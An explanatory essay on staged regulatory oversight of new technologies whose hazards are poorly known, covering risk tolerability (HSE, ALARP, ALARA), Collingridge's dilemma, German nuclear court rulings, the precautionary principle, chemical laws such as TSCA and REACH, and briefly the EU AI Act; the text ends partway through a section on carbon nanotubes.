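# Staged oversight of new technologies whose hazards are poorly known

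## The problem: deciding before the hazards are known

Under staged oversight, regulators widen permission to use a new technology in steps, each depending on evidence from the one before. Governments turn to this approach when they must decide on a technology before anyone knows how much harm it can do, and when the company or laboratory developing it knows more about it than they do. Refusing permission outright may deprive the public of something valuable, but granting it without limits may spread harm that is hard to reverse. Regulators have long used versions of staged oversight for medicines and genetically modified organisms, and governments and companies are now working out how it could apply to the most capable AI models.

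### Hazard, exposure, risk and residual risk

An egg can illustrate the basic terms. Some eggs carry salmonella, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. The salmonella is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm, whatever its likelihood. Exposure begins only when people eat the eggs, and it grows with the number of people who eat them, how often they do so and for how many years. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, in this case the chance of falling ill and how bad the illness would be. EUFIC's *Hazard vs. Risk* (2024), a leaflet from a European food-information council, uses this example to contrast the high risk for someone who eats the egg raw with the low risk for someone who cooks it thoroughly. Cooking is a safeguard, and the risk that remains after it, from a runny yolk or a contaminated chopping board, is the residual risk.

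These meanings are close to those in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international federations of standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. ISO and IEC treat exposure as part of likelihood, along with the chance that something goes wrong and the chance of avoiding harm if it does. They also warn against taking "safe" to mean "free of risk", since every product has some residual risk, and how much people should tolerate depends partly on a society's values.

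A separate term for exposure is useful because a regulator who does not understand a hazard can do little about the hazard itself, but can still limit how many people are exposed to it.

### Three states of knowledge

Food scientists know what can go wrong with eggs and can count how often it does. The same is rarely true of new technologies. People tend to use "uncertainty" for three conditions that are useful to separate. *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's review of a century of regulatory case histories, gives an example of each, with dates.

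Sometimes people know the possible outcomes and their odds. Since about 1965, for example, people have known which diseases asbestos causes and roughly how often. Sometimes people know what might happen but have no sound basis for saying how likely it is. From 1969 onwards, regulators knew that antibiotics in animal feed might breed resistant bacteria that infect humans, but could not estimate how likely this was. Sometimes nobody has thought of the outcome. Nobody considered that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer until chemists proposed a mechanism in 1974. CFCs were inert in ordinary conditions and, by the usual tests, less hazardous than the substances they replaced.

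The agency calls these conditions risk, uncertainty and ignorance. The distinction between the first two goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who used "risk" only for measurable uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Regulators use the word more broadly, to mean likelihood combined with severity, so the labels "known odds", "unknown odds" and "unimagined outcomes" cause less confusion. A poorly characterised hazard is one whose likelihood, severity or mechanism nobody can yet estimate with useful precision.

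The labels describe what people know at a given date, so a substance can move between them. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, was an unimagined outcome until 1959, by the agency's dating, and a known one a few years later.

Experts under pressure to give a clear answer often present unknown odds as known. In *Keep it complex* (2010), the science-policy researcher Andy Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none. Results across the 63 studies differed by several orders of magnitude, enough to support almost any ranking of the technologies. Some of that spread presumably reflects different choices about what to count, but a minister who read only one study would not have seen how much the results differed.

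A regulator can judge something about how bad a new technology's hazards would be even before knowing what they are. *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter in which the agency's editors distil the case histories, points out that chemists knew from the outset that CFCs would persist for years and spread around the globe. Any problem they caused would therefore be slow to go away. The chapter proposes such properties as warning signs. But it draws them from cases in which harm did occur, and those cases cannot show how many harmless substances regulators would have held back by relying on the same signs.

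### Collingridge's dilemma

People usually learn more about a technology's hazards as it is used, but use also makes the technology harder to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this conflict, now named after him, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot tell which changes it needs. Once the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow", in the phrase that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

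Collingridge illustrated the problem with the motor car, an example Croy (1996) works through in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 designers and lawmakers could have changed the car easily, but they had no way to foresee smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but change is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this growing difficulty "entrenchment". Other technologies develop around the first one until changing it means changing them too, and companies and customers gain reasons to resist.

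*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) sets out two ways around the problem: forecast the consequences earlier, or keep regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence as it comes in. Collingridge had no faith in forecasting and wanted both the technology and the rules to be flexible. He thought a good decision under ignorance was one that was easy to correct, meaning that a mistake would come to light quickly and cheaply and do little damage before someone fixed it. Genus and Stirling list the features he took as signs of inflexibility, which are long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle. Building many small units leaves more room to change course than building a few very large ones, but it gives up some economies of scale.

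Croy objects that if prediction is impossible, the advice to stay flexible gives no guidance on how flexible to be. Correctability costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how frequent and how serious the mistakes will be. A car maker in 1908 who could not foresee smog could not have priced a programme to monitor it either. Croy thinks some effects are more predictable than others. Those of the electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to foresee than those of the first cars had been. The objection is a good one, and it means a regulator needs early use to be small enough to correct and informative enough to show how much correction is worth paying for.

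Writers on AI now routinely cite the dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", which is that legal institutions cannot keep up with technical change. It also reports that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

### Where the dilemma is mild and where it is severe

Some technological risks have been brought under control since 1980, although Collingridge's argument, taken literally, would make this impossible. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, law professor Edward Parson tries to explain why some risks have proved manageable and others have not. He looks at how well people understand each risk and how much legal, political and technical power they have to act on it. Strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

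According to Parson, the easiest risks to manage come from new technologies that do harm in familiar ways. A new factory process, for example, may emit a pollutant that chemists have understood for decades. Even then, regulation tends to come late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before governments began to clean them up, but regulation caught up because growing traffic made the harm harder to deny and engineers showed that cleaner engines were affordable. Parson adds that late regulation works only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

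Parson counts nuclear power and civil aviation as successes for a different reason: their risks are well controlled. Analysts struggle to calculate those risks in advance, because accidents are rare and have complicated causes. But engineers can build in several layers of protection, a fairly small number of competent organisations run the equipment, and almost nobody opposes strict safety rules in principle. Parson cites about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected cancer deaths from the Chernobyl accident of 1986, against an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone. The Chernobyl projection is contested (an earlier United Nations figure was 10,000), and Parson concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge a system whose worst accidents are very rare.

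Parson's third, odder group of successes involves conceivable catastrophes from scientific research itself. In the early 1970s biologists worried that the first experiments in splicing DNA might release a dangerous organism. Later scares concerned particle colliders and laboratory work to make lethal influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals. Experts could not agree whether the danger was real. But public agencies fund much of the research, the scientists know one another, and a moratorium is feasible. The DNA and collider experiments went ahead after review, and nothing terrible followed. Parson allows that this may reflect sound judgement or luck, and we cannot tell which from these cases. A pause on American funding for the influenza work was still in force when he wrote.

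Among the difficult cases, Parson gives most weight to newly discovered ways of doing harm. Smog from car exhaust, pesticides accumulating in wildlife, acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer all came to light when a scientist showed that something widely used and thought benign was harmful. Such findings are bound to be disputed at first, partly from honest scientific doubt and partly from self-interest. Governments may also lack the legal powers to respond. Parson concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does, which is a useful correction to Collingridge, who did not distinguish the two.

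Risks are also hard to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology. The effect of smartphones on road safety, for example, depends more on drivers' habits than on the phone, and cheap methods of cooling the climate might weaken the will to cut emissions. Nobody can learn much about such risks until people have the technology, and by then the regulator has to police the behaviour of many scattered users, often against strong claims of personal liberty.

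The last hard case is technologies whose boundaries are unclear. Parson cites artificial intelligence, synthetic biology and nanotechnology as examples of single labels that cover very different activities. A rule that targets the label can restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work, and researchers can get around it, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

Parson's six groups are illustrative and overlap, and he sorted them with hindsight. A regulator facing a new technology may not know which group it belongs to. CFCs, for example, would have looked like a familiar kind of chemical with none of the known harms. Parson expects hard cases to become more common and proposes two changes. First, risk assessment should allow disciplined speculation, including about how people might want to use a new capability. Second, governments should be more willing to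 act early, even on research, and accept that they will sometimes control too much. For this to be tolerable, regulators must be able to tighten or loosen the controls as they learn, and technically competent bodies need more authority to do so. Parson admits that this approach would weaken democratic accountability and make things harder for the companies and researchers under the rules.

### The regulator's tools

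Most regulation of technology combines a handful of instruments:

- A ban forbids people to make, sell or use something.
- Prior approval obliges the developer to obtain permission first.
- Standards lay down what a product must do, or what it must not contain or emit.
- Disclosure duties oblige the developer to report test results, ingredients or accidents to the regulator or the public.
- Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterwards.

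To write a good standard, a regulator must already know what can go wrong and how to prevent it. Liability requires no forecast, but it applies only after someone has been hurt, and money does not undo every injury. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, argue that forecasting works so poorly for emerging technologies that governments should rely more on measures that limit damage once it appears, such as monitoring after sale, product recalls and back-up systems. They accept that the case for acting beforehand is much stronger where harm is likely to be serious and irreversible. The precautionary principle, which also addresses such harm, holds that lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify leaving a serious threat unaddressed.

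All these tools except a blanket ban require information, and the developer usually has more of it than the regulator. The developer chose the design over the alternatives, ran the tests, and hears first from customers when something fails. It also has commercial reasons to keep the results private. Outside experts do not always close the gap. Genus and Stirling cite the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure.

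The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes facts that someone knows but that never reach the decision-maker from facts that nobody knows. Disclosure duties can help with the first kind, but they could not have revealed the threat to the ozone layer in 1970, because nobody yet knew of it. Discovering facts of the second kind takes research or experience of the technology in use.

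Staged oversight is meant to provide that experience while the technology is still easy to change. Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels by drone. The regulator first permits a few dozen drones to fly over farmland in daylight. The company must collect evidence at this stage by recording every fault, near miss and crash. The regulator may then allow the next stage, attach conditions to it, delay it or refuse it. If the evidence is good enough, wider use follows, perhaps over a small town, and the process repeats. The method depends on the early stage revealing the faults that matter later, and on the regulator being able to refuse wider use when it does. A drone that flies safely over fields may still fail among tall buildings, and a company becomes harder to stop as it gains customers.

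## Residual risk and who may accept it

A delivery drone that has a spare motor and a parachute and is banned from flying at night can still fall on somebody. The risk that remains after these safeguards is called residual risk. It can be large, and probably is when a company has chosen few safeguards. Before a regulator allows wider use, somebody has to decide whether the residual risk is low enough, and people disagree as much about who should decide as about what level is acceptable.

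### Acceptable, tolerable and negligible

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, to publish guidelines on how much risk from such plants was tolerable. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) takes the view that the public can follow the numbers and wants to, though many experts at the time disagreed. It gives three everyday words separate meanings.

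People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are ready to take it more or less as it is. They treat a risk as negligible when it hardly affects what they do, as with the yearly chance of about 1 in 10 million that lightning will kill them. Whoever manages a tolerable risk has to keep looking for ways to reduce it, but can largely stop once the risk is acceptable.

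HSE treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable, and the regulator should normally refuse the activity whatever its benefits. Below about 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and inspectors do not usually ask for further precautions. In between, the company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

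| Yearly chance of death | Example (Britain, around 1990) | Place in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend | A risk people choose, outside the limits |
| 1 in 1,000 | High-risk jobs in industries such as mining | Limit for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accidents | Limit for the public |
| 1 in 1 million | Gas fire or explosion at home | Broadly acceptable from here down |
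| 1 in 10 million | Lightning | Negligible |

The upper limits are high. By HSE's figures, a British man of 20 had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying in the next year from any cause, so a job at the workers' limit would more than double that chance. Risks above the limits are refused, but most risk reduction comes from the ALARP requirement.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed by a rock fall. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether the mine's owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. The owner escapes liability only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. This puts the burden of proof on the owner and favours safety, since a measure must go ahead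 even if it takes somewhat more money, time or trouble than it is worth.

Under HSE's guidance to its inspectors, a company cannot plead that it is too poor to pay, because inspectors must hold all firms to the same standard. If several options pass the test, the company must take the one that leaves the lowest residual risk, even if another is much cheaper. An old plant may keep a higher residual risk than a new one, because adding equipment later costs more and can itself be dangerous. A company also cannot count a risk as gone if it has only moved it. If fans pump fumes out of a workshop, for example, the company must subtract the harm to people outside from the benefit to the workers.

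Inspectors usually compare what a company does with established good practice in its industry, without anyone calculating risk against cost. A new technology has little established practice to copy, so risk has to be weighed against cost explicitly.

### A worked example

Suppose a factory has 50 workers, each with a 2 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. A new safety system would cut that to 1 in 10,000 and would last 25 years. Suppose also that preventing one death is worth £2 million, and that a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at three times the benefit.

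- Deaths averted: 50 × 1/10,000 × 25 = 0.125
- Value of averting them: 0.125 × £2 million = £250,000
- Most the factory must spend: 3 × £250,000 = £750,000

If the system costs £600,000, the factory has to buy it, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. The factor of three is only an illustration. HSE has no formula for it but says it should rise with the risk. The sum above also leaves out the possibility of many deaths at once, which HSE wants the judgement to reflect because the public minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each.

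Suppose the starting estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, but the system still halves the true risk. If the true risk is 2 in 100,000, the system averts 0.0125 deaths and the ceiling falls to £75,000, so the factory may refuse to buy it. If the true risk is 2 in 1,000, the ceiling rises to £7.5 million, but the workers then face twice the limit, which is intolerable, and the factory must reduce the risk or stop work whatever the ceiling. The new system would only bring the risk down to the limit, and the owner would then have to look for further reductions.

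So, depending on the risk estimate, the same factory with the same equipment available might have to spend £75,000 on safety or might have to close. HSE suggests that the tilt towards safety compensates to some extent for imprecise estimates. Here the tilt is a factor of three, so it makes up only for estimates that are up to three times too low. HSE adds in a footnote that estimates tend to be least certain for unlikely events with grave consequences. A tenfold error is modest for a new technology. The energy studies that Stirling compared differed by far more, even though they dealt with power stations that had been running for decades.

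### The American retreat from ALARA

Radiation protection's version of the rule is "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, which has applied in the United States for 50 years. Dose limits set the most radiation that workers and the public may receive, and ALARA requires nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses as far below those limits as is practical (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, Associated Press).

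In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, to reconsider ALARA. The Energy Department dropped the rule for its own reactors first. Then, on 1 July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed replacing it with a "graded approach", which would keep the dose limits the same but increase a facility's duties as doses approach them. According to the American Institute of Physics, officials expected to issue final rules in November 2026. News outlets had reported no final rules by early December.

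The dispute concerns the risk from low doses. ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which holds that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. The NRC proposes to drop ALARA while keeping the model. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the agency is abandoning a principle that follows from the science it confirms. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* summarises the agency's argument that ALARA is too ambiguous and makes companies needlessly cautious. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the standards for exposure "are not changing".

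Nieh is right about the limits, but if the model holds, a worker just under the limit still runs a greater risk than one far below it, and a limit alone creates no duty to reduce that extra risk. In HSE's terms, the change would move many doses from tolerable towards acceptable. The practical effect is hard to judge. Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*, a law firm's briefing, notes that existing licence holders would not have to change their programmes, and McDermott reports that Nieh expects the change to affect mainly companies designing new, smaller reactors.

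Britain has kept ALARP but faces similar pressure. In November 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a government-commissioned review, argued that regulators and companies apply the rule too cautiously and called for clearer guidance on when a risk is low enough.

### The Kalkar decision

Limits and cost ratios need numbers, and German judges had to decide what the state owes its citizens when those numbers aren't available. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more plutonium fuel than it consumes, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. The first court dismissed the claim. The appeal judges worried more about what a plutonium economy might mean for public safety and civil liberties. They thought parliament should have set more concrete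 criteria for such reactors, and they referred the question to the country's highest court.

Germany's Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. It did not say how much risk could remain. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) upheld the Act. The court held that parliament had to make the basic choice for or against nuclear power, and had done so by passing the Act. Parliament did not have to express the safety standard in figures, because fixed rules would fall behind the science and leave people less well protected. The court distinguished three standards that a law can use: "generally recognized technical rules", which lag behind new technology; the "state of the art", which moves faster; and existing scientific knowledge, which is the most demanding and is the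 one the Act used. The executive would apply that standard and judge the remaining risk, since it could adjust safety measures more readily than parliament could. The probability of an accident had to be as low as possible, and the worse the potential harm, the lower it had to be.

The best-known passage explains why the law allows some residual risk. Knowledge that rests on experience is always provisional, so nobody can rule out harm with absolute certainty. A law that demanded such certainty would forbid the state to approve almost any technology. Officials must therefore rely on "practical reason". The uncertainties beyond its threshold are inescapable, so all citizens must bear them as members of society. Nuklearia's *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a pro-nuclear leaflet, quotes the passage to argue against Germany's decision to give up nuclear power.

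The court uses "residual risk" more narrowly than engineers do. An engineer would call the 1 in 10,000 risk that remains in the factory example residual. But somebody has estimated that risk and could perhaps reduce it, so the court's argument from inescapable uncertainty does not justify accepting a risk of that kind.

In a later case, a German woman living in Zurich wanted the German government to intervene against the particle collider at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, because she feared it would create small black holes that might destroy the Earth. The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear her complaint. It repeated that the graver the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and it said that an apocalyptic outcome must be scientifically ruled out for all practical purposes. But the state does not have to disprove every warning by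 experiment. A complainant has to give a coherent account of how the harm could come about, and even the few scientists who thought the danger possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models. Without such a requirement, the court said, officials could not tell warnings worth pursuing from mere prophecy.

The minimum is sensible, but it excludes dangers that nobody can yet explain. In 1970 nobody could have given a coherent account of how CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Under the court's reasoning, that danger would have been an inescapable residual risk that everyone had to bear until chemists proposed a mechanism four years later. The doctrine determines who bears an unimagined harm, but does nothing to make one less likely beyond requiring the state to look for dangers early.

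In the Kalkar ruling, the court held that parliament might have to revisit its choice if new developments called it into question. *A Farewell to Residual Risk* (Kersten 2012) describes how parliament did so after the Fukushima accident in Japan, voting 513 to 79 to close every German reactor by the end of 2022. The government's ethics commission had reported that the risks of nuclear power had not changed but people's perception of them had. Kersten finds it odd that German law now treated nuclear power as too dangerous to keep while still considering it safe enough to run for another decade.

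### When the company does the judging

In the Kalkar case a public authority judged the remainder. Other laws leave the first judgement, and often the only one, to the company.

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, does not set an acceptable level of risk. The manufacturer's senior managers set a policy on acceptable risk, and the company writes down its criteria before it assesses the device. It then evaluates each risk that remains after its safeguards. If a risk fails the criteria and further safeguards are impracticable, the company may still justify it by showing that the medical benefit outweighs it. The company then judges all the remaining risks together, since several small risks can add up to a large one.

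Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act adopts much of this scheme for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's creditworthiness. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it cannot remove, and then inform the organisations that use the system. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable", but the provision does not specify who judges or set a threshold. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance, and an authority reviews the judgement only if it investigates later. Developers of frontier AI models make comparable judgements under policies they write themselves.

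The formula suits a pacemaker better than recruitment software. A patient usually receives both the benefit and the risk of a device, and can discuss them with a doctor. With recruitment software, the employer saves time while the applicant bears the risk of an unfair rejection, often without knowing it. The Act also covers harm to fundamental rights, which has no measure equivalent to a yearly chance of death. A provider could judge such a risk acceptable for reasons that the applicants would reject.

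No provider has yet had to meet the requirement. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

### Consent

The farmer at Kalkar never agreed to live beside a fast breeder reactor. HSE concedes that once society regulates a risk, the people who bear it no longer decide for themselves whether to accept it, and the benefits may go to others. A dam, for example, endangers people who live near it and serves people further away. A critic can fairly say that a limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public allows a company to impose a chance of death on strangers who did not choose it and may gain nothing from it.

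One reply, which repeats the Kalkar argument, is that giving each person a veto would stop almost everything, including dams and road traffic. Unanimous consent therefore cannot be the test for accepting a risk, but a particular risk could still be unfair to the people who live closest to it.

HSE's own answer is that only public debate, elected institutions and the courts can settle who should bear which risks. That has some force where a parliament has openly chosen a technology, as the German one had, but much less where a manufacturer makes the decision internally. Elections also exclude some of the people at risk, including foreigners downwind and future generations. Kersten quotes the historian John McNeill's estimate that some nuclear waste will stay lethal for 24,000 years.

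Regulators can also set lower limits for risks that people did not choose, although this reduces the risk without making it voluntary. HSE observes that the public expects imposed risks to be far lower than risks people choose, and the British limit for the public is a tenth of the limit for workers. Workers are paid, but a miner in a town with one employer might have little choice about accepting the risk.

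Compensation also matters. Kersten describes what the sociologist Ulrich Beck called the "risk contract", under which society allows dangerous activities as long as somebody takes precautions and somebody pays if they fail. The contract works for a drone that falls through a greenhouse, but not for nuclear power, which Beck criticized because it could cause damage that nobody could control or make good.

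All of these replies are weaker when the hazard is poorly known, because voters and neighbours cannot agree to a harm that nobody has described. People can still agree to a limited trial if they know how many of them it will affect, how long it will last and who can stop it. The judges relied on something similar in the case of the Kalkar reactor, which never went into operation. They did not ask parliament to settle the consequences of a whole industry of fast breeders, because Kalkar was only a prototype, meant to inform a decision that parliament would take in the 1990s at the earliest.

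## Acting when the odds cannot be estimated

ALARP helps little when nobody has a good estimate of the risk. The best-known advice for that situation is the precautionary principle. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American law professor Cass Sunstein traces it to German environmental policy of the 1970s and reports versions of it in at least fourteen international documents.

### Weak and strong forms

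Versions of the precautionary principle differ a good deal. At the 1992 Rio summit, governments declared that, where a threat is serious or irreversible, a "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify putting off cost-effective steps to protect the environment. This version is weak because it rules out one excuse for delay but still allows a government to do nothing for other reasons.

In 1998 a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and issued a statement that went further. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and adds that whoever proposes an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". This is a strong form of the precautionary principle, although Sunstein remarks that its strength depends on what the proposer has to prove.

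Under intermediate versions, a regulator might keep an activity some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm, or require the best available technology unless the company can show that the risk is negligible. Sunstein regards the weak forms as truisms, but useful ones. He cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain to be a problem.

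### The argument and the objections to it

The case for precaution rests on three premises: serious or irreversible harm is possible, proof may come too late to prevent it, and people can bear the burden of some measure against it. The conclusion is that the government should act now and review the measure as evidence comes in. All three premises and the conclusion are open to objection.

Nobody can show that a new food colouring has no chance of doing serious harm, so a rule triggered by the mere possibility of harm would apply to every product. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which explains how the EU intends to apply the principle, therefore sets a threshold. Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and have scientists evaluate it as fully as the data allow. A minority opinion may be enough if the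 scientists who hold it are credible. Like the German court's test in the collider case, this threshold leaves out harms that nobody has yet imagined.

The second step, that proof may come too late, is strongest for harms that take years to appear. Suppose 100,000 people start using a product each year, and 1 in 1,000 of them develops a fatal disease 20 years later. By the time the first patients fall ill, 2 million people have used the product. Even if the regulator bans it that day, about 2,000 of them will die. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, the European Environment Agency found that in most of its case histories, the harm had already spread well beyond where people first noticed it by the time strong evidence arrived.

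But if the suspicion is mistaken, an early ban deprives the same 2 million people of the product without protecting anyone. The agency's case histories mostly cover suspicions that proved right. The Rio wording partly meets this objection because it applies only to serious or irreversible threats. Where harm appears quickly and can be undone, waiting risks little and the argument for acting early is weak. Supporters of the Wingspread wording cannot give this answer because that wording has no such limit.

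Most of the controversy concerns the third step, which holds that a bearable measure exists. In 2001 the American government was deciding whether to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. By Sunstein's figures, the stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives, or about $1.8 million to $40 million per life. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also feared that the expense would force some local water suppliers to close, and that people would then dig their own wells, whose water would contain far more arsenic.

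Sunstein thinks such side effects are typical. Long trials keep dangerous medicines off the market, but they also keep useful ones from patients who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the EPA tried to ban asbestos, some of the likely substitutes were also known to cause cancer. If the strong form forbids any option that might cause harm, and every option, including inaction, might cause harm, then it forbids them all. Sunstein objects that such a rule gives no guidance. He argues that people think it does because they notice some risks and overlook others, especially familiar ones.

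One reply is that officials need not apply the principle so blindly. The European Commission tells them to compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, and Sunstein himself finds most of its guidance sensible. The law professor Noah Sachs goes further in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), defending the strong form as a rule about who has to prove safety. Read this way, it mainly makes companies research their products, which is hardly paralysing. But a rule that puts this burden only on newcomers favours whatever is already in use. A nuclear company would have to prove its reactors safe while existing coal plants kept running. Sunstein's objection seems to me decisive against the strong form as a general guide to choosing between risks, but much weaker against a duty to produce evidence.

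The conclusion, "act now and review", depends on somebody actually carrying out the review. The Commission sets six conditions for precautionary measures:

- They are proportional to the level of protection the EU has chosen, and a total ban is not always proportional.
- They treat comparable situations alike.
- They are consistent with earlier measures in similar fields.
- They rest on an examination of the benefits and costs of action and inaction.
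- Officials review them as new scientific data appear.
- They can make somebody responsible for producing the missing evidence.

World Trade Organization rules on food safety and on animal and plant health also let a country restrict a product provisionally when evidence is insufficient, but the country must seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The Commission interprets "provisional" as depending on scientific progress rather than a fixed date, so a restriction could last indefinitely if nobody did the research.

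Sunstein suggests scaling the response to the evidence, so that a weak suspicion leads to research, a stronger one to a public warning, and a stronger one still to controls. The OECD imagines a regulator deciding whether to approve the first steam engine, knowing what we know about global warming, and suggests small trials and periodic reviews in place of a simple yes or no. Small trials might have shown that boilers could burst, but they could not have shown that burning coal on a vast scale would change the climate. Only the later reviews could have caught that, and by then the engine would have been well entrenched.

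### When no data arrive

The burden of proof determines who must produce evidence and what happens if nobody does. For most products sold in Europe, consumers and their associations must show that a product is dangerous. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the Commission's guidance, lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as exceptions. Industrial chemicals are a good case for comparing the alternatives because US and EU laws have handled the burden of proof for them in three different ways.

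The American law is the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, which Congress rewrote in 2016. The European one is REACH, a 2006 regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Its slogan is "no data, no market".

| Situation | TSCA, 1976–2016 | TSCA since 2016 | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical already on sale when the law began | About 62,000 stayed on sale without review | EPA must evaluate them in order of priority | Companies had to register them, with final deadlines in 2018 |
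| New chemical | 90 days' notice to EPA, with no minimum set of tests | Notice as before, still with no minimum set of tests | Registration from 1 tonne a year per company, with more tests required as tonnage rises |
| Too little data to judge | Production could start unless EPA acted in time | EPA must restrict or forbid production until it has enough data | No manufacture or sale without a complete registration file |
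| Restricting a chemical in use | EPA had to prove unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome remedy | EPA must prove unreasonable risk, judged without regard to cost | Authorities must show unacceptable risk, but for some listed substances the company must justify continued use |

Under the original TSCA, ignorance worked in the company's favour. To make a company test a chemical already on sale, the EPA generally had to show first that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that people were exposed to a great deal of it. It could therefore need evidence of harm in order to obtain evidence of harm. A company that had run no tests had nothing worrying to report, and so had a reason not to look. (Some companies did look and kept the results to themselves, which is a separate problem.)

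Restricting a chemical was even harder. In 1989 the EPA banned most products containing asbestos. It had far more evidence about asbestos than it would ever have about a new substance, but in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail.

The 2016 amendments changed how the EPA handles new chemicals it knows too little about. The agency must now reach a decision on each new chemical before production starts, and it can order tests directly. It can also limit its permission to particular uses, which in effect creates a later decision point. According to National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026), a company that wants to put such a chemical to a significant new use must notify the EPA at least 90 days beforehand, and cannot begin until the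 agency has reviewed the notice and taken any action its findings require.

REACH makes companies responsible for providing safety evidence from the start. It requires more evidence at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes produced a year, because tonnage is a rough measure of exposure and exposure is likely to grow with it. Registration does not amount to approval, since the European Chemicals Agency checks whether each file is complete but examines only a proportion of them in depth. For some long animal studies, a company may register with a proposal to do the test instead of a result, so the slogan "No data, no market" slightly overstates the requirement.

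### Carbon nanotubes

Carbon nanotubes show how much these rules depend on what counts as a new substance. A nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder, often a few billionths of a metre wide. Graphite, another form of carbon, has been used in pencils for centuries. But some nanotubes are long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibres, and in 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues found that injecting long nanotubes into the abdomens of mice caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos. This result was a reason for concern, but it could not show how many workers would inhale such fibres or what would happen to them.

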